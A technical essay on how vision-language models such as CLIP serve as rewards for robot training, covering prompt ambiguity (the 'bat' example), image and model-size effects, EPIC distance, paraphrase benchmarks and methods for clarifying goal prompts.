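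Across 32 OpenCLIP models, more data and larger networks did not improve results on position or time. Some generative models did much better. Qwen2-VL 7B, an open model from 2024, scored 98.3% on position but only 56.1% on negation.

*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) found a similar pattern by measuring how much each word contributes to CLIP's match score. Words for visible things contributed more than abstract words such as "left" and "right". It concluded that word frequency was not the cause, which seems to contradict Kamath and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible, because "right" can be common in captions but rarely describe a position.

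CLIP has the same limit with body poses. According to *PoseScript* (2022), it works well for simple descriptions such as "person sitting" and "the person has their arms raised up", but fails on detailed ones. *UniPose* (2024) attributes CLIP's difficulty with fine detail to the coarse captions it was trained on, and adds a second image encoder trained to locate points on the body. Specifying both knees, the angle of the back and the position of each hand could therefore make a prompt complete to a human reader but barely change the CLIP reward.

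### Eight poses for a simulated humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues showed how much short prompts can achieve. They trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, using only the plain cosine reward and the first prompt they tried for each pose. Each prompt in the table began with "a humanoid robot", and the rater's criteria were often more specific than the prompts.

| Rest of the prompt | What the rater required | Success rate |
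| --- | --- | --- |
| "kneeling" | Both knees on the floor, without losing balance | 100% |
| "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | Seated, knees on the floor and facing out, feet facing in | 100% |
| "standing up" | Standing without falling | 100% |
| "standing up, with both arms raised" | Standing with both arms raised | 100% |
| "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | On the floor in the side splits, legs stretched | 100% |
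| "standing up with hands on hips" | Both hands at the base of the hips | 64% |
| "standing up on one leg" | Balanced with only one leg touching the floor | 0% |
| "standing up, with its arms crossed" | Arms crossed, with hands merely touching not enough | 0% |

For each pose, they trained with four random seeds and kept the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. One author then watched 100 episodes and counted an episode as a success if the robot met the criterion for at least half of it. A robot that held the pose only briefly would fail, so 0% doesn't mean the robot never crossed its arms.

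Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing, since only the arms differ. They suggest that standing on one leg may be very hard or even impossible for the simulated humanoid because it has round feet. Neither explanation involves the prompt. They also tried other prompts and settings for the three poses, without any major improvement.

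Wording probably isn't the main cause of these failures. "Arms crossed" and "on one leg" match the rater's criteria closely. "Hands on hips" is a little more ambiguous, because a robot with its hands at its waist might satisfy an ordinary reader but not a rater looking for hands at the base of the hips. That could explain some of the 36% of episodes that failed.

The successful prompts leave more open. "Kneeling" can mean on one knee, but the trained robot knelt on both, as required. Either CLIP scored that pose higher or balancing on two knees was easier, and the success rate doesn't show which. "Standing up" is even ambiguous, since it can mean rising to one's feet or being upright. Rewarding the robot at every step favoured the second sense, which the rater had in mind, because a robot can stay upright for a whole episode but can't keep rising.

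Rocamonde and colleagues expect prompts with too little information to remain a risk even with better models, and the risk to grow as tasks become harder to describe in one prompt. They recommend monitoring the trained agent independently. For complex tasks, they suggest specifying the reward in several steps, perhaps with a model that can discuss the task with the user.

### The same words with different pictures and models

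Changing only the images can make a failing prompt succeed. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the kneeling prompt succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised this to 91%. Replacing the moving camera with a fixed one, angled slightly down at the robot, raised it to 100%. The prompt stayed the same, so the original failures can't be due to missing words alone.

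Rocamonde and colleagues found the same effect in MountainCar, a simple simulation in which a car has to climb a hill. They failed to train an agent on the default line drawing. After they added realistic textures, again keeping the prompts the same, agents succeeded every time for most strengths of goal-baseline regularisation.

They suspect that realistic images work better because they resemble CLIP's training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) supports this with its finding that a CLIP model's accuracy on a test image is strongly related to the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training set. That paper tested image classification, so applying its finding to rewards is an inference.

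Model size had an even sharper effect on kneeling. Agents trained with three smaller CLIP models (RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14) had a 0% success rate, while those trained with ViT-bigG-14, then the largest public CLIP model, had a 100% success rate. These results come from two random seeds per model, and RN50 also differs from the others in architecture and training data. The two largest models share their general design and data source, so the difference between their results is better evidence for an effect of size.

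Wording could partly explain even that jump. The rater required both knees on the floor, so a robot trained to kneel on one knee would have counted as a failure. If the smaller models favoured one knee and the largest favoured two, the jump would partly reflect different defaults for an underspecified prompt. Poor vision is the likelier explanation, though, because colour and camera affected the results.

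Baumli and colleagues saw a more gradual improvement. In a simulated house where an agent had to find, lift and move objects, they increased the reward model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Larger models judged success more accurately on stored episodes, and agents trained with them performed better on the simulator's own measure.

Kamath and colleagues' results for position show that larger models don't improve everything. A larger model also can't recover information that nobody wrote down. It may guess the intended goal better, but if two engineers use the same prompt and scene for different goals, any fixed model will give both the same reward.

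### EPIC distance

Rocamonde and colleagues also compared the rewards directly with human labels to avoid training and watching an agent for every variation. They used EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021. EPIC puts two reward functions into a standard form that removes differences with no effect on the best policy, such as a constant added to every reward. It then measures how strongly the two functions correlate.

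For a pose, the human reward $R$ is 1 if a frame shows the goal and 0 otherwise. The distance simplifies to

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and the labels, $p$ is the share of frames that show the goal, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the mean CLIP rewards of goal and non-goal frames, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the CLIP rewards. A distance of 0 means perfect correlation, about 0.71 means none, and 1 means that the two rewards are exactly opposed.

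An agent seeks out the frames that score highest, whereas $\rho$ averages over many frames. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore overstate the role of $\rho$ when they write that the quality of the best policy under a CLIP reward depends entirely on it.

| Pose | Frames | CLIP reward | Human label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both knees down | 500 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Standing | 490 | 0.20 | 0 |
| One knee down | 10 | 0.32 | 0 |

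The correlation is about 0.97 and the EPIC distance about 0.12, which looks very good. But if the agent can reach all three poses, it should learn to kneel on one knee, because that pose earns the most reward.

The labels also depend on how the labeller interpreted the prompt. If the labeller accepted either kind of kneeling, the same CLIP rewards would have an EPIC distance of only 0.02. EPIC distance therefore counts a mismatch between the prompt and the labeller's criterion as an error of the reward model.

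In the kneeling experiments, EPIC distance fell smoothly as the CLIP models grew, while the success rate jumped from 0% to 100%. The distance was useful for ranking the models but couldn't predict the model size at which training would start to work. The choice of test frames may also have mattered, since they all came from an agent trained with the largest model. An agent trained with a smaller model could have found high-scoring poses that weren't in those frames.

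### What a single picture can't show

Some goals are clear in words but impossible to judge from one image. To run, a robot has to alternate its legs, but a reward based on single images is highest for whichever pose looks most like running. The robot can earn that reward by returning to that pose repeatedly.

Luo and colleagues tested this by adding different visual rewards to the simulator's own reward for running. The average return was 648 out of a possible 1,000 with the simulator's reward alone. It fell to 15 when they added a reward based on the single-image method of Rocamonde and colleagues, and rose to 749 with their own method, MVR, which scores short videos from several angles. The single-image method used ViT-H-14, the model size that had failed at kneeling, so still images may not be the only reason for the low score. In a separate comparison, MVR also did worse when it used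 CLIP scores for images instead of video scores.

The best camera angle depended on the task. For running, training with only the rear view gave an average return of 875, compared with 611 for the front view. For sitting on the chair, the side views worked better, probably because they show the distance between the robot and the chair. A prompt can't make up for a camera that hides the relevant detail. These averages come from three random seeds, and some vary widely.

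Depth causes a related problem, because a gripper in front of a ball can look as if it is touching the ball in a picture from one camera. If the reward model scores that picture as contact, the agent can earn a high reward by lining up the gripper and the ball along the camera's line of sight. Rewriting the prompt "A robot gripper touching a red ball" wouldn't help, because it is already clear. A second camera to the side would show the gap.

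Some facts are not visible even with video and extra cameras. Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or grasp stability, so it may not detect a failing grip until the object visibly slips. In the baseball bat example, the engineer could add "firmly" to the prompt, but a loose grip and a firm one might look identical.

Highly simplified images are also difficult for CLIP. *Subgoals as Compass* (Choi, Jeong and Han, 2026) splits tasks in the grid world Minigrid into ordered steps and gives CLIP a small set of example images to help it recognise the current step. The method also withholds rewards for images unlike the examples. Agents learned better than with existing rewards, and CLIP needed no further training. The examples probably helped CLIP with the simplified images, but the method also changed the goal descriptions, so the gain can't be attributed to better vision alone.

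### Telling the causes apart

An engineer can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, starting with a fixed set of frames showing the intended result, likely mistakes and ordinary scenes. For kneeling, the engineer can place the simulated robot directly in each pose without training it. If the intended pose scores highest but a trained robot never reaches it, the problem is probably in the physics or the learning algorithm. This test would help diagnose why the robot failed to stand on one leg.

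If the wrong frame scores highest, the engineer can change the wording, the rendering and the model one at a time. It is best to compare how the frames rank under each prompt, because one prompt may produce higher scores than another for every image.

| Change | Result | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the missing detail to the prompt | The intended frame moves to the top | The prompt was unclear, and the model can use the detail |
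| Add the missing detail to the prompt | The order stays the same | The model ignores the detail or can't see it in the frames |
| Reword the prompt without changing its meaning | The order changes | The score depends on phrasing |
| Change the textures or camera | The intended frame moves to the top | The model had trouble with the original picture |
| Change the textures or camera | The wrong frame stays on top | The prompt, or a fault of the model that better pictures don't fix |
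| Use a larger model | The intended frame moves to the top | The smaller model saw too little, or the larger one has a better default |
| Use a larger model | The wrong frame stays on top | The prompt may be unclear, or both models share a weakness |

No single row is conclusive. For example, in the Android experiments by Baumli and colleagues, "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", perhaps because it resembles a caption. But the apps included Chrome, Clock, Messages and Phone, whose names have other meanings, so "on Android" may also have helped by making clear that "Clock" was an app.

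Wording can also change a score when the goal is clear. *Reward-Zero* kept the goal the same and used several prompts to make a generative model describe the same frames, then checked whether the descriptions captured the robot's progress. The best two prompts gave the right result for 12 of 18 steps forward. Another prompt offered "No actions completed" as a possible answer, and the model gave that answer for every frame, so it got none of the steps right.

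Comparing two reward models of the same size can also be useful. Liang and colleagues trained a real robot arm to put a bowl on a table, using rewards from either Robometer or RoboReward-4B, which are both based on four-billion-parameter versions of the same open model. The arm succeeded in 20% of trials before training, 55% after training with RoboReward and 85% after training with Robometer. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm moved the wrong object. Since the instruction was the same for both, the difference probably came from how the reward models were trained.

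For the two bats, the engineer could score frames of the arm holding each object under "a bat", "a baseball bat" and "a toy bat". If the object named by the longer prompt scores higher in several renderings, the original word was probably the problem. If the toy still scores higher under "a baseball bat", the engineer should check the picture and the model before rewriting the prompt again. For example, the baseball bat may be pointing at the camera, so that only a small circle of wood is visible.

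## Tests of whether rewards follow meaning or wording

Scoring the same behaviour under several prompts can test a reward model for two properties. A model has paraphrase invariance if it gives the behaviour the same reward under differently worded goals with the same meaning. It has sensitivity to sense if the reward changes when context changes the meaning of a word in the goal. Researchers have measured paraphrase invariance on a large scale for robot reward models, but apparently nobody has published a test of sensitivity to sense.

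Write $R(\tau, l)$ for the reward that behaviour $\tau$ gets under goal prompt $l$. A model is paraphrase invariant if, for any two prompts $l$ and $l'$ with the same meaning,

$$R(\tau, l) = R(\tau, l') \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

For the second property, take two prompts that contain the same ambiguous word. The context in $l_1$ fixes one sense, the context in $l_2$ fixes the other, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are behaviours that match those senses. The model is sensitive to the sense if

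$$R(\tau_1, l_1) > R(\tau_2, l_1) \quad \text{and} \quad R(\tau_2, l_2) > R(\tau_1, l_2)$$

Training doesn't usually require a prompt and its paraphrase to produce identical rewards, since a paraphrase that raises every reward by the same amount usually does no harm. In *reWordBench*, a test of reward models for text, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) mostly check whether a rewording changes which of two answers scores higher. They distinguish this robustness from sensitivity, the response to a changed meaning. *PARC* (2025), which varies the prompts of vision-language models, similarly separates rewordings that should leave the answer unchanged from changes of meaning that should alter it.

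A reward model can be fully invariant to paraphrase and still fail to distinguish between a word's senses. For example, it could score every "bat" as the animal, whatever the rest of the prompt says.

| Goal prompt | Arm holds the baseball bat | Arm holds the toy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "a robot arm holding a bat at baseball practice" | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "at baseball practice, a robot arm gripping a bat" | 0.2 | 0.9 |
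| "a robot arm holding a bat at a toy zoo" | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The two baseball prompts are paraphrases and get identical rewards, so this model would get full marks on a paraphrase benchmark, even though it would train the arm to choose the rubber animal in the baseball setting. The opposite failure is also possible. A model might score the right object higher in both settings, yet lower all its scores when "gripping" replaces "holding".

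Neither property helps with the engineer's original prompt, "a robot arm holding a bat". Nothing in the prompt shows which kind of bat is meant, so a model could pass both tests and still give the toy a higher reward.

### The same goal in other words

The largest paraphrase test of robot reward models is *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026). It has 2,390 recordings of real robots, each labelled with the progress the robot made, and 21,673 verified paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per recording. Lexical paraphrases change the words, syntactic ones change the sentence structure, and action-goal ones presumably switch between an action ("open the drawer") and its result ("the drawer is open").

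Jeung and colleagues found that rewording the instruction often substantially changed the progress that both proprietary and open models predicted for the same video. Sometimes it changed the judgment from failure to success. Predictions shifted more as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced the effect. The predictions of reward models trained on robot recordings changed much less with rewording.

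If a model counts any score above 0.5 as success, a move from 0.48 to 0.52 flips the verdict, while a move from 0.6 to 0.9 does not. Changes in the progress scores are therefore better evidence of instability than flipped verdicts. *GridWM-Judge*, which tests vision-language models as judges of agents in simple grid worlds, also finds that harmless changes in wording can alter their verdicts, as can changes in the order of the evidence or in how the scene is drawn. The paper suggests that the models often fail to keep track of how each action changes the scene, in which case the wording would change a judgement that was already unreliable.

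Lexical rewrites are the most relevant to ambiguity because a new word brings its own senses. Replacing "bat" with "club" removes the animal sense but adds golf clubs and nightclubs. If the reward then changes, the model may be responding to a real difference in meaning between the two sentences.

Plain CLIP is also sensitive to synonym swaps. *PRSM* (Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues, 2025) searched a collection of pictures of people with a caption and then with a paraphrase of it, and measured how many of the 100 best-matching images the two searches shared.

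| Change to the caption | Share of the top 100 that stayed |
| --- | --- |
| "an image of" becomes "a picture of" | 89.1% |
| "an image of" removed | 78.5% |
| One describing word replaced by a synonym | 69.9% or 73.9%, depending on the word |
| Both describing words replaced | 63.1% |
| Whole caption paraphrased by a language model | 64.2% |

These overlaps matter for a cosine reward because an agent seeks out the highest-scoring images. Replacing two words changed more than a third of those images. But Schlegel and colleagues point out that few synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so some of the changes may be correct.

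They also report that the complete rankings are almost uncorrelated, with Spearman correlations of 0.04 or less. That is hard to believe for "an image of" and "a picture of", which share 89 of their top 100 images, so the overlaps are safer evidence than the correlations. Correlating the two sorted lists of image identifiers instead of the rank each image received could produce such low numbers, but this is only a guess.

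Fine-tuning on paraphrases can make CLIP less sensitive to wording. In one example from *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (2024), ordinary CLIP retrieved different images after "guy", "cutting" and "tiny" replaced "man", "slicing" and "small". In another, it retrieved different images for two queries that differed only by the word "was". The fine-tuned version returned the same images for both wordings in each example, although it did slightly worse than ordinary CLIP on one query.

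### Stable because the instruction hardly matters

A model can also give stable results because it makes little use of the instruction. The clearest evidence comes from robot policies, which produce movements instead of a score. How much a policy's performance drops therefore doesn't predict how a reward model will behave, but the same testing method works for both.

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of such policies on 4,092 paraphrased instructions. All the simulated tasks start from the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. Success rates fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. Renaming objects, such as "cooktop" for "stove", lowered success more than rephrasing the action. In 80–96% of failures the arm took a substantially different path from the correct one, which Kim and colleagues interpret as the policy attempting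 the wrong task rather than executing the right one badly.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, added a second test, in which they gave each policy the instruction for another task in the same scene. If the robot still completed the original task, its success did not depend on the instruction. Across three policies and four sets of tasks, paraphrases lowered success only where success depended heavily on the instruction. Two of the policies did worse on only one set, where all of their success depended on the instruction. Their steady results on the other three sets are poor evidence that they followed the meaning of the paraphrases.

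The weakest policy, OpenVLA, needed the instruction nearly everywhere, and in one set a single paraphrase cut its success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%. Further training with paraphrased instructions removed this loss, while the same amount of training with the original instructions did not. The policy trained on paraphrases still depended on the instruction as much as before, so a policy can become less sensitive to wording without ignoring the instruction.

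Deciding what counts as a paraphrase is also difficult. In the study by Li and colleagues (2026), one author checked 240 paraphrases that a language model had approved as equivalent, and judged that 78 of them changed the task. The losses stayed similar when the team counted only the others. Some rewordings in *LIBERO-Para* are also loose. One replaces "bowl" with "container", which would be ambiguous in a scene with a bowl and a jar.

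When a prompt contains an ambiguous word, even a careful checker may be unable to decide whether another prompt is a paraphrase of it. "A robot arm holding a baseball bat" is a paraphrase of "a robot arm holding a bat" if the engineer meant a baseball bat, but a different goal if the engineer meant a toy animal. A benchmark therefore has to specify the intended sense of the word before it can test how rewards respond to changes in wording.

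### Training for equal scores

Wu and colleagues trained a text reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Their model scores a response $y$ to a request $x$, and each training example also has a human rating $s$ and an automatic paraphrase $\tilde y$ of the response. The training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y))^2\right]$$

The first term fits the model's score to the human rating. The second penalises any difference between the scores for the original and the paraphrase, with a weight $\alpha$ of 10. The evaluation measured how often the model gave the better of two responses the higher score, before and after 28 kinds of alteration, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks.

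| Kind of request | Ordinary training, original text | Ordinary training, altered text | Consistency training, original text | Consistency training, altered text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Consistency training raised accuracy on altered text in every category except safety, but lowered accuracy on the original text in all four categories. Most of the gain came from alterations other than paraphrases. The accuracy lost to paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points in chat, hardly changed in harder chat (6.6 to 6.4) and rose slightly in reasoning (4.9 to 5.5).

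It is uncertain how well Wu and colleagues' method would work for goal prompts. They paraphrased the responses because paraphrasing the requests had worked less well in early trials, and a goal prompt serves as the request.

The same penalty could also make the model worse at distinguishing the senses of a word. Suppose a program paraphrases "a robot arm holding a bat" as "a baseball bat" half the time and as "a toy bat" the other half. For a video of the arm holding the toy, the two paraphrases should score 0 and 1. If the original prompt scores $r$, the penalty is proportional to $r^2 + (r-1)^2$, which is smallest at $r = 0.5$. A video of the baseball bat gives the same result, so the penalty would push the model towards scoring both videos 0.5. Equal scores are defensible when the prompt gives no context, but if the prompt mentions baseball practice and the program ignores it, the training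 would teach the model to ignore it too.

### The same video under other instructions

*RoboReward* changes instructions to change their meaning. Most public robot recordings show successes, so a reward model trained on them learns little about failure. For each successful video, a program therefore writes other instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" should get partial credit and "clean the pot on the stove" should get none.

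GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans instructions on which it should score 1 to 4. A smaller language model writes these instructions, and GPT-5 mini rejects any that don't fit their score. The program also cuts successful videos short, so that they should score less than 5 on the original instruction.

The videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million robot demonstrations, and from RoboArena, where people set tasks for robots and graded the results. The dataset has 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for the benchmark. No task description appears in more than one part, and a person checked every benchmark example.

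The researchers used the training examples to fine-tune two open models. The benchmark measures the mean absolute error of the predicted scores $\hat r_i$ against the correct scores $r_i$, on the scale from 1 to 5:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i - r_i|$$

The larger model, RoboReward 8B, had an error of 0.665, compared with 0.892 for the same model before fine-tuning and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a lower error, 0.63, for the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

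Leaving out both the altered instructions and the shortened videos raised the smaller RoboReward model's error from 0.845 to 1.450. Leaving out only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. Neither change made much difference on the RoboArena part of the benchmark, which already contains natural failures.

Lower error was also associated with better training on a real robot arm. The researchers trained the arm on two tasks with each reward source and tested each resulting policy in 20 trials.

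| Source of the reward | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

An average error can hide the mistakes that matter most for an ambiguous word. RoboReward 8B's error ranged from 0.100 on one set of recordings to 1.394 on another. The average also does not show whether the model overrates the wrong object.

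Training on altered instructions teaches the model something close to sensitivity to word sense, because it must score the same video differently for different instructions. But those instructions differ in wording, and no step in the procedure requires using the same word in a different sense. For scores of 3 and 4, GPT-5 mini must keep the original name of the main object in its plan. The final check also rejects examples whose object names don't match the video, and it treats a real object and its toy version as different things. It might therefore reject an example that called a rubber animal a "bat".

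### Describing the video before judging it

An instruction can bias a reward model towards judging that a task succeeded. Memmel and colleagues showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for rewards for "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a short program that rewarded each frame for how much it differed from the previous one, so any movement counted as progress. They call this confirmation bias and attribute it to training on human feedback, which can make models less likely to challenge a user's assumptions. But the program never checks the state of the shirt, so the model may just as well have ignored the instruction.

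Their remedy, D&A (short for "Describe & Assess"), divides the work. For a video $o$ and an instruction $l$, the reward is

$$R(o,l) = A(l, D(o))$$

where $D$ describes what the robot did without seeing the instruction, and $A$ compares that description with the instruction without seeing the video. Before it scores anything, $A$ has to write down what the scene would look like if the task were complete.

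Hiding the instruction from the describer made the scores worse at first, because the descriptions left out objects that mattered. Memmel and colleagues therefore added a step that sees both the instruction and the video and lists the objects in the scene. The describer gets this list but isn't told which objects the task involves. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well each version ranked good, mediocre and failed attempts. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement with the true order, and 0 means none.

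| Version | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.486 |
| Written success criterion only | 0.561 |
| Hidden instruction only | 0.343 |
| Hidden instruction and success criterion | 0.457 |
| Hidden instruction, success criterion and object list | 0.626 |

So the full method works better than an ordinary prompt, but the written criterion and the object list are essential to it. Hiding the instruction doesn't guarantee an accurate description. In an example from the appendix to *RoboReward*, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to open a drawer. When asked only for a detailed description of the video, the model still wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and dragged the box along. For a successful attempt that it had scored 2, its description stopped with the gripper ready to grasp. These errors come from how the model processed the video.

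A robot told to "put the fruit in the bowl" at first kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded only 10% of the time. Its success rate reached 100% in about 90 minutes with D&A's rewards, but ended at 5% with TOPReward, which scored the cone and the banana about equally.

With an ambiguous word, the result would depend on the success criterion $A$ wrote. An engineer could notice the wrong sense by reading that criterion, but not by looking at a CLIP score. However, $A$ already has the description when it writes the criterion. It might decide that "bat" means the toy if the description says the arm lifted a rubber bat, and that it means the baseball bat if the arm lifted that instead. Both episodes would then receive the full score. Memmel and colleagues didn't test this, and writing the criterion once, before any video, would avoid the problem.

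They did run a test that resembles the missing one. They paired every task's video with every task's instruction and checked whether only the matching pairs scored high. D&A gave mismatched pairs no reward, and models trained on robot data also separated matching pairs from mismatched ones. Other methods without such training did not. This makes it less likely that trained reward models are stable in *ROBORMBENCH* because they ignore the instruction altogether. But the instructions in this test name different objects and actions, so a model can pass by matching words to things in the video.

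### A two-by-two test of word sense

A test of sensitivity to word sense must keep the ambiguous word the same and change its context. For "bat", this requires two prompts and two videos recorded at the same table, with both kinds of bat in view.

| Goal prompt | Arm lifts the baseball bat | Arm lifts the toy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The robot is packing for a baseball game. It picks up the bat." | $a$ | $b$ |
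| "The robot is putting away toy animals. It picks up the bat." | $c$ | $d$ |

The model passes if $a > b$ and $d > c$. Both comparisons are within a row because an agent trains on one prompt at a time.

Two numbers summarise how a model passes or fails. Its sense effect $S$ is how far the context shifts the preference between the objects, and its lean $L$ is its average preference for the baseball bat:

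$$S = (a-b)-(c-d), \qquad L = \tfrac12\big[(a-b)+(c-d)\big]$$

The model passes exactly when $S/2$ is larger than the absolute value of $L$. Suppose the four scores are $a = 0.25$, $b = 0.27$, $c = 0.21$ and $d = 0.29$. Then $S$ is 0.06, so the context shifts the reward in the right direction. But $L$ is −0.05, so the toy still scores higher when the robot is packing for baseball. A researcher who reported only that the context had an effect would miss this failure.

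Results over many words should be scored by the share of tables with both rows correct. A model that always favours the more common meaning gets one row right in every table, so it scores 50% on rows but 0% on tables. Random guessing would get 25% of tables. SemEval-2023 doesn't separate these cases, because a model can earn points whenever the more common meaning is correct.

A model might also pass by matching "baseball game" to the baseball bat without using the word "bat". To check this, the researcher can replace "the bat" with "the object" and see whether the preference stays the same. To see whether the shortcut matters in practice, the researcher can score a third video, of the arm lifting a baseball glove. If the glove scores as high as the baseball bat under the first prompt, the agent could learn to pack the glove.

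Adding plain prompts such as "a bat", "a baseball bat" and "a toy bat" would help explain a failure. Wording each row in several ways would also test whether rewards stay the same under paraphrase, provided people first confirm that each wording still specifies the intended sense.

Good test words have two senses that a robot can act on. A nut can be food or a fastener, glasses can be for drinking or for reading, and a chip can come from a potato or a computer. Verbs can work too. Dusting a cake means putting powder on it, while dusting a shelf means wiping dust off. To test "dust", the researcher would film both actions on both objects, so that the two videos of each object differ only in what the arm does.

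The scoring would be cheap. Testing twenty words with two contexts, two videos and five wordings of each prompt would require 400 scores. Memmel and colleagues report that D&A took 24 to 58 seconds and cost at most 6 cents per video with various Gemini models. At the highest of those figures, the scoring would take about six and a half hours and cost $24. Recording the videos would probably take longer.

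## Rewriting the goal before training

An engineer who writes the goal "a robot arm holding a bat" knows before training starts which kind of bat they mean, so they can make that clear in the prompt. They could do this in five steps.

1. Look up the words in the prompt and keep every sense the camera could show. For "bat", these are the club and the animal. This step helps even if the engineer has forgotten about the rubber toy, because the dictionary still lists the animal.
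2. Choose the intended sense and write it down.
3. Rewrite the prompt to fit only that sense, for example as "a robot arm holding a wooden baseball bat". The clarifying words come before "bat" so that they can change the vector at "bat" itself. Adding "not the animal" is risky because CLIP tends to ignore "not".
4. Score sample frames of the arm holding the baseball bat, the toy, both and neither.
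5. Train only if the frames with the baseball bat alone score highest.

With the invented two-dimensional vectors from earlier, the original prompt fails step 5 because holding both objects scores highest. The prompt "a robot arm holding a baseball bat" passes.

A prompt that passes may still not be good enough if the toy is easier to reach. In the earlier 50-step example, the total reward under the clearer prompt was still higher for grabbing the toy early than for grabbing the baseball bat late. Step 5 should therefore also include a comparison of the total reward for each outcome over a whole episode.

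Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. Na, Kang and Koo (2025), in *Prompt Disambiguation for Text-to-Image Generation*, automated the first three steps for an image generator. Ogezi and colleagues tested sense-specific descriptions in image classification. Rocamonde and colleagues scored labelled frames of a humanoid, as in step 4, but not to compare senses of a word. None of them trained an agent before and after clearing up an ambiguous word. Among reward methods, RoboStep and D&A come closest to step 3. Both use a model to write out what success looks like, but neither looks up a word's senses.

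### An automatic version for image generators

Na and colleagues' program first finds the dictionary form and part of speech of each word $w_i$ in a prompt $P$. It then retrieves the word's glosses $g_{i,j}$ (short definitions of its senses) from WordNet. One encoder turns the word in its sentence into a vector, another does the same for each gloss, and the program scores each gloss by the inner product of the two:

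$$s_{i,j} = \langle E_C(P,w_i),\, E_G(g_{i,j})\rangle$$

Let $s_i^*$ be the highest score for a word and $s_i^{**}$ the second highest. The program clarifies the word only if

$$s_i^* - s_i^{**} < \tau_A \quad\text{and}\quad s_i^* \ge \tau_C$$

The first condition requires the two best glosses to be close, which the program treats as a sign of ambiguity. The second requires the best gloss to fit well enough to use. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, then rewrites the prompt using the chosen glosses. For example, it rewrote "A boy holds a black bat" as "A boy holds a dark-colored (black) baseball bat".

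The evaluation used ten ambiguous prompts from the V-LAB benchmark. Stable Diffusion XL generated ten images from each original prompt and ten from its rewritten version.

| What the images showed | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sense people would expect | 51% | 81% |
| Another sense | 36% | 15% |
| A mixture | 13% | 4% |
| Prompts with the same reading in all ten images | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

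This is a large improvement, but Na and colleagues tested only ten prompts and judged the images themselves. They also didn't test having the language model rewrite the prompts without glosses, so the dictionary's contribution is unclear.

Some rewrites added details. A "light bag" became a "small, lightweight rectangular bag", although the original prompt didn't mention size or shape. These additions may do little harm in a picture, but in a goal prompt they could lower the reward for picking up a light bag that is round.

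The first condition could also cause problems for a reward. The program doesn't clarify a word when one gloss is clearly the best match, but CLIP may not favor that sense as clearly as a text-only model does. For goal prompts, clarifying any word that has another visible sense would be safer, even when the sentence seems clear.

### When the program picks the wrong sense

The main objection to automatic rewriting is that the program may confidently choose the wrong sense. For example, Na and colleagues' program turned "A man stuck in a jam" into "A man trapped in a thick layer of fruit preserve", and the generator drew a man trapped in fruit preserve.

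The program changes a word only when its two best glosses have similar scores, so the scores for "jam" must have been close. The confidence test didn't help because it uses only the best score. A more cautious design could stop at such near ties and show the engineer both glosses.

In other cases, the prompt doesn't show which meaning is intended. The program rewrote "Glasses on the table" to specify drinking glasses, though nothing in the prompt rules out spectacles. Na and colleagues count this as a success. "A robot arm holding a bat" is ambiguous in the same way, and a program given only the text has to guess.

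Choosing a word's most common sense isn't reliable. Ogezi and colleagues tried this for the 100 class names in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and had to correct 18 of the names by hand. For instance, "ray" was interpreted as a ray of light instead of the fish.

A wrong rewrite can be worse than the ambiguous prompt. Suppose the program interprets "bat" as the animal and the new prompt has the vector (0.2, 0.98). Holding the baseball bat then gets a reward of 0.2 instead of 0.6. Even with no toy on the table, progress towards the baseball bat gets only a third of the original reward, so it is harder to distinguish from the model's errors.

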